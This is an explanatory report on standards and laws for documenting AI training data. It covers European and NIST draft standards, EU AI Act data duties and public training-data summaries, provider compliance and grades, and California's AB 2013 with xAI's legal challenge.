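CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing standards to support the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. The two that concern datasets most directly are the drafts prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283, on measuring and managing bias. They matter more than ISO/IEC 5259 for companies selling in Europe, because a company that follows a standard the European Commission has accepted as harmonised is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

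The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. The first standard to reach public enquiry did so that same month, but it concerned quality management systems, not datasets.

In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST released its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets and AI Models*. NIST prepares a zero draft with outside contributors before handing it to a standards body, so that formal negotiations start from an existing text. This one has a template for datasets, another for models, and appendices that extend them. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) write that such drafts usually come from workshops and small writing teams and are then transferred to ISO.

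The zero draft is closer to datasheets than to the DDS, because it is a template for recording what a dataset's makers know rather than for judging whether the data are good enough. Croissant records similar facts in a machine-readable file, so the two would be most useful together, with the standard specifying what people must document and Croissant specifying how to store it.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz argue that templates like NIST's cannot keep up with practice. They propose regularly comparing the template with the documentation on Hugging Face and updating it to match. As a trial, they downloaded more than 1.5 million model descriptions, which took almost 18 days. About a third of the site's 2.3 million models had no description.

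A serious weakness of the proposal is that Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat common practices as best practices. Even popular dataset cards give little space to biases and limitations, so a template based on them would shorten the section that most needs expanding. The comparison is also crude, because a card counts as matching the template if a single heading overlaps with one of the template's by a quarter of its length, or by half under a second measure. They used descriptions of models even when testing the template for training data. Their tools would be more useful for finding topics that the template has missed than for deciding what to drop.

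### What each requires on representativeness

| Document | Requirement | Who checks | Number set? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | Operational proportions in the performance test, broad coverage in training | The project's own experts | No | Draft since January 2021, no known adopter |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | The right distribution and independent sampling, for all three sets | The applicant, then EASA | No | Guidance, with rules proposed in November 2025 |
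| ED-324/ARP6983 | Full range and specified distribution for each parameter | The applicant, then the aviation authority | The applicant specifies the distribution | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Whatever the organisation's requirements specify | The organisation, or an auditor it hires | No | Main parts published in 2024 and 2025 |
| CEN-CENELEC drafts | Requirements in support of the AI Act | Mostly the provider itself | Not settled | Drafts in October 2025, planned for the end of 2026 |
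| NIST zero draft | A written description of the data | Readers | No | Proposal of September 2025, intended for ISO |

The DDS and EASA disagree about how representative training data should be. EASA asks for attention to representativeness in each of the three sets, whereas the DDS lets a team add examples of a rare case, such as violet signals, to the training set. EASA allows altered copies and synthetic images to correct a lack of representativeness, but extra violet signals would make the training set less representative. The DDS's position makes more sense for rare, dangerous cases.

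EASA also loosely describes representative data as sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)", but a uniform distribution may not be the right one. Uniformly sampled landing angles, like those in LARD 2.0, are unlikely to match the distribution of angles in real approaches.

None of the published texts gives a figure for how close the match must be. A universal threshold would probably be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. Drawing on the MLEAP project, the Concept Paper concludes that applicants must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and extensive expert judgement. EASA managed the two-year project, and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out.

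Even if the standard sets no threshold, an authority can check the order in which an applicant did things. EASA tells applicants to set the requirements for their statistical technique before they choose it, to avoid justifying a result afterwards. Different measures can give conflicting results on the same data, as in the sun-elevation example, so a team that chose its measure after seeing the results could pick the most flattering one. If the plan already names the measure and the tolerance, an inspector can see whether the team changed them.

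### Are such standards worth having?

One objection to these standards is that some must be bought. ISO sells the parts of 5259 separately, and EUROCAE and SAE sell their standards too, so a small laboratory or a passenger group may never read the rules that a dataset is said to meet. The DDS, EASA's guidance and the NIST draft are free. Drafts of paid standards are sometimes open for a limited time. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) let non-members register to read and comment on the text for about six weeks. This helps people who want to influence a standard, but not those who need to check a claim after the standard is published.

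The objection that standards are slow is stronger. The ED-324 committee has worked for seven years on a first edition that excludes reinforcement learning and the most critical systems. The DDS shows the risk of working quickly. A small group produced it within about two years of first meeting, and it still has drafting errors and no known users outside the group's own circle. Many of the 1,800 comments on ED-324 presumably concern similar errors. A slow process can also produce a standard that regulators in several countries accept, which a quick draft by a single research programme is unlikely to achieve.

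The hardest problem is writing a standard general enough to cover many machine learning functions. The 2021 white paper compares machine learning with the Kalman filters that aircraft use to find their position, which also depend heavily on statistical assumptions about their inputs. The standard DO-229 can specify the type and number of tests for these filters in detail because engineers have precise statistics on satellite errors, gravity and the upper atmosphere. The working group notes that the same approach to machine learning would require a separate standard for each function.

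Writing a detailed specification would be worth the effort for a few functions. Railways could agree on one for signal-reading datasets, with the share of night images, a minimum number of independent sequences in fog and a maximum error rate for each signal state. Signals are similar across a national network, and the operator has the timetables and weather records to support the figures. A specification would be much harder to write for a general text dataset, which has no fixed function. A broad standard can at most require the dataset's makers to name a target population and show how they compared the data with it.

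The best argument for general standards is that they establish common terms. In the DDS, data are "accurate" if they resemble what the system will receive in service. Cappi and colleagues quote the ED-324 definition, in which accuracy is faithfulness to the real value, and apply it to labels. EASA's glossary gives three meanings for "independence". Without a shared definition, a supplier could truthfully certify data as accurate in one sense to a customer who needs the other, and an auditor could not say which of them was wrong.

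## Legal duties to document training data

Most of the standards described so far are voluntary, but two laws require some developers to document their training data. The EU's AI Act sets quality criteria for the data used to develop high-risk systems and requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. California's AB 2013 requires a similar disclosure for generative AI. As of December 2026, only the two disclosure duties apply.

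| Duty | Covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and technical documentation (AI Act, Articles 10 and 11) | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| The same | High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 |
| Public summary of training content (AI Act, Article 53(1)(d)) | General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
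| The same | Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
| Public disclosure (AB 2013) | Generative AI available to Californians | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### Data for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or scoring credit, or it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system that recognised pupils at a school gate would probably count, because the sensitive purposes include identifying people by their faces at a distance.

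Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required complete and error-free data without the words "as far as possible", a standard that probably no large dataset could have met. Even ImageNet's validation set, a standard benchmark, contains thousands of wrong labels.

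The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place and setting. Labeled Faces in the Wild would meet neither requirement for the school, because it contains few children and few faces seen from above. The supplier could add other photographs, because Article 10 allows several datasets to meet the criteria together.

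Article 10 also lists what a provider's data management has to cover, including the origin of the data, labelling and cleaning, assumptions about what the data measure, a search for harmful biases, and any gaps in the data. Much of the list resembles the DDS, and neither sets numerical requirements. The European standards still in draft are meant to supply the detail.

Checking for bias can require sensitive information. A provider can't tell whether its images cover every skin tone if nobody recorded skin tone, as with SLICE-3D. But EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments extend that permission.

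Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it current. Annex IV sets the minimum contents and mentions datasheets by name. The datasheets must describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The annex doesn't refer to the questions proposed by Gebru and colleagues or to any other fixed list, so two providers could submit very different datasheets. Regulators and, for some systems, outside assessors read the documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

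The railway signal recogniser and the aircraft landing aid fall outside Articles 10 and 11, because the Act leaves rail and aviation to sector-specific laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes AI rules for those sectors, so EASA has proposed AI rules for aviation.

The later dates come from an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal would have started the high-risk duties once supporting standards were ready, or on the two new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept only the fixed dates that Leaseurope reports. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would otherwise have applied.

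Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains the delay as a way to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. That is a fair reason, given how late the European drafts are. The delay also means the Act's quality criteria for training data will not bind anyone for another year.

### The public summary, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. It does not set quality requirements for the data.

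The duty also applies to open-source models, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it used for the modification. A provider that keeps training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change.

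Providers have to use the six-page form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, and describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". In the table below, a crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically.

| Field | What the provider enters |
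|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Contact details for the company and any EU representative |
| 1.2 Model | Names and versions, release date in the EU, any earlier model it builds on |
| 1.3 Overall data | Text, images, audio or video, with size in broad ranges, types of content, latest collection date and languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
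| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether rights holders licensed any, and a description of data from other third parties |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Crawler names and behaviour, collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider used people's prompts or data from its other services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether AI models generated any of the data, and which models |
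| 2.6 Other sources | Anything not covered above |
| 3.1 Copyright | Measures to respect owners who opted out of data mining |
| 3.2 Illegal content | Measures to avoid or remove it |

The form requires much more detail in some fields than in others. For text, field 1.3 offers three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The amount of training text for two models in the middle range could therefore differ by a factor of 10,000. The campaign group Open Future had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for adopting the group's categories of data source but requiring less detail.

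In the EU's public summary of training data, companies need to give little more than a "yes" for licensed data. Field 2.3, which covers scraped data, requires much more detail, so a newspaper checking whether a company copied its site would look there first. Companies must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, though small companies may list the top 5%, or 1,000. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the 10% rule was unclear to people who had to apply it.

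Article 53 also requires providers to keep a longer technical file and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. The file covers how the provider chose the data, how many data points there are and how the provider checked for bias. Open-source providers are exempt unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### How many providers have complied

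Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the first count of public training-data summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By January 2026, almost six months after the duty began, they had found four, all from small or open developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they suspect that large companies were using the year before enforcement to disclose as little as possible.

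Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The number of training data summaries rose quickly around that date. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August, and its tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80 from 28 providers. These now include ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, whereas in early August MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary.

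The totals overstate coverage. Of the 16 summaries the Lab has yet to grade, 12 are Microsoft's, and several of those are for old models. The Lab also lists 46 models, 14 of them from Google, that seem to need a summary but have none that it could find. That list is preliminary, since Google sometimes publishes one summary for a family of models. Four companies (IBM, Almawave, ServiceNow and Writer) appear only on the list of missing summaries.

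The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary of their training data, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. No fine over a summary is known so far.

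### How specific the summaries are

The Lab grades each summary out of 242 points for transparency (whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, open and understand them). The counts below come from the 64 grades in its tally, with plus grades merged.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
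| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The A grades for transparency went to small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Lab's August review, explains the low marks. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although field 2.3 asks for them. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the version, and each version holds different pages. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which site owners need in order to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

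These grades are the judgment of researchers who want more disclosure. The Lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, one person scores each summary and a second checks it, and rights holders haven't tested whether the weights reflect their needs. A grade of C therefore doesn't prove a breach, but the domain lists are missing regardless of how the fields are weighted.

Blankvoort and colleagues gave each part of the form a transparency score. Two of the first five documents show what the scores measure. The Swiss AI Initiative published a summary for its Apertus models that follows the form closely. Microsoft's file for Phi-4 has similar headings but is not presented as the legal summary.

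| Part of the form | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled data | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% |

Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all laws on personal information. The section on user data was missing. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, though, so the model doesn't need a summary until August 2027.

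Part of the gap between small projects and large laboratories reflects what they trained on, because it is easier to write a perfect summary for simple data. The researchers marked the usefulness of four sections of the Apertus summary as not applicable, which suggests that the project had no private, crawled, user or synthetic data to describe, and a plain "no" earned full marks. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed data, also scored well, though its summary contained fairly little information. Bielik, a Polish model with more crawling to declare, scored 84% for transparency and 51% for usefulness on the section about crawled data.

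The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older and broader rating of openness by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found the same weakness. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed some questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored highest, with 95, yet the Lab could find no EU summary for four of its Granite models. IBM may well have published much of the information elsewhere, but a rights holder comparing providers would have to look for it.

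### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its terms. The summary has to cover 12 topics:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the data serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, in ranges if necessary
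4. The types of data
5. Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
10. When the developer collected them, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used them
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

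The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system. It has no exemption for small companies or open models, but it exempts systems that serve only security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it by suing under its general law on unfair competition.

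Companies have published disclosures, but these are broad. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems under a few headings, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. The disclosure covers sources and dates but names no specific source, and because it describes all systems together, it cannot be used to compare two OpenAI models. xAI's disclosure also lists only broad groups of data.

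xAI sued California in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It argues that the law forces it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, and that the law is too vague and takes its property without compensation. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product, like other disclosures to consumers, and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to reveal.

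On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which the state may regulate more freely, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Its decision will concern only whether to block the law temporarily, and developers must still publish the disclosures in the meantime.

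At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The lack of a clear limit is xAI's best point. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* quotes the court's description of the statute, under which a summary must address the 12 topics but is "not limited to" them, so a developer can't be sure when it has disclosed enough. xAI's trade secrets argument looks weaker, because the company has already published a disclosure that reveals very little and California has taken no known action against it.

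### Named sources or trade secrets

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. A publisher that opted out in 2024 needs to know whether and when a crawler copied its pages anyway. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists this as one purpose of the training-data summary. Privacy regulators need to know whether the data are likely to contain sensitive information, and researchers want to study what the models learned from. As *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed, a company's liability can also depend on where it got its copies.

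Developers argue that their choice of data is valuable because competitors don't know it. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what to collect. This argument has some merit, because a ranked list of domains would show which parts of the web a company thought worth collecting. But anybody can crawl the same public sites or download Common Crawl. The filtering, the mixture and the paid contracts are harder to copy, and the EU form requires developers to disclose almost nothing about them. Blankvoort and colleagues add that companies also became secretive to avoid liability, and a trade-secret claim protects them against lawsuits as well as competitors.

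The security argument against disclosure is that a list of sources helps attackers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of a large public image dataset for $60 by buying expired web domains that the dataset still linked to. But that dataset published the address of every image, while the EU form asks only for the names of the biggest domains, which are less likely to expire. A company can also reduce the risk by checking that a page hasn't changed since somebody reviewed it.

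The weakest objection is that training datasets are too large to document. A crawler records the address of every page it downloads, so a program can add up the text from each domain. If a crawl covered 20 million domains, a list of the top 10% would have 2 million names, which is too many for a six-page form but would fit in a small downloadable file. Identifying every work and its owner would be far harder, but neither law requires it.

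A company that refuses to publish a list of the websites it crawled could let website owners prove that they control a site and then ask whether and when the crawler visited it. Competitors would still not see the full list. This would help illustrators less, since other people may have copied their drawings to sites they don't know about.

Neither law provides a routine way to check whether a disclosure is true, though courts can do so slowly. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta had identified only nine magazine issues over 17 years as training material, and the judge called the idea that it had used no others "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A summary that named no magazines would have given the plaintiffs no specific claim to dispute.

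### What a datasheet asks and the laws don't

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure won't make companies accountable as long as the practices and reasons behind their datasets stay hidden. Comparing the laws with a datasheet largely supports this argument.

| Subject | Datasheet | Annex IV (high-risk) | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
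| What it describes | One dataset | The data behind one system | All the data behind a model | All the data behind a system |
| Intended reader | Users of the dataset | Regulators | Rights holders and the public | The public |
| Where the data came from | Yes | Yes | Large public datasets and top domains by name | Sources or owners |
| Which people appear | Yes | Only as a main characteristic | No | No |
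| Whether they consented | Yes | No | No | No |
| How people labelled the data | Yes | Yes | No | Types of label only |
| Unsuitable uses | Yes | Elsewhere in the file | No | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No | Opt-outs and licences | Yes |

If providers filled them in properly, the two public disclosures could help a newspaper learn something about its rights, but they wouldn't help an engineer judge whether the data suit a task. For example, neither would show that a hate-speech dataset had no annotators who spoke the dialect in it, or that a collection of faces contained hardly any children.

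This is partly sensible, because developers may train a language model on thousands of datasets, and nobody could read a full datasheet for each. But they also train models on smaller sets that they build deliberately, such as examples of good answers written or rated by people. These sets strongly affect how a model behaves, and their annotators worked from written instructions. Datasheets for these sets alone would address much of Orr's criticism with modest effort.

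The gap will matter more once Article 10 applies. Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model to sort job applications. It will have to show that the data it used for the adaptation are representative, but most of what the model learned came from data the company has never seen. Article 53 entitles the company to some information on the type and provenance of those data and how the provider curated them. If that information is as general as most of the public summaries, the company will have to look for bias by testing the finished system.
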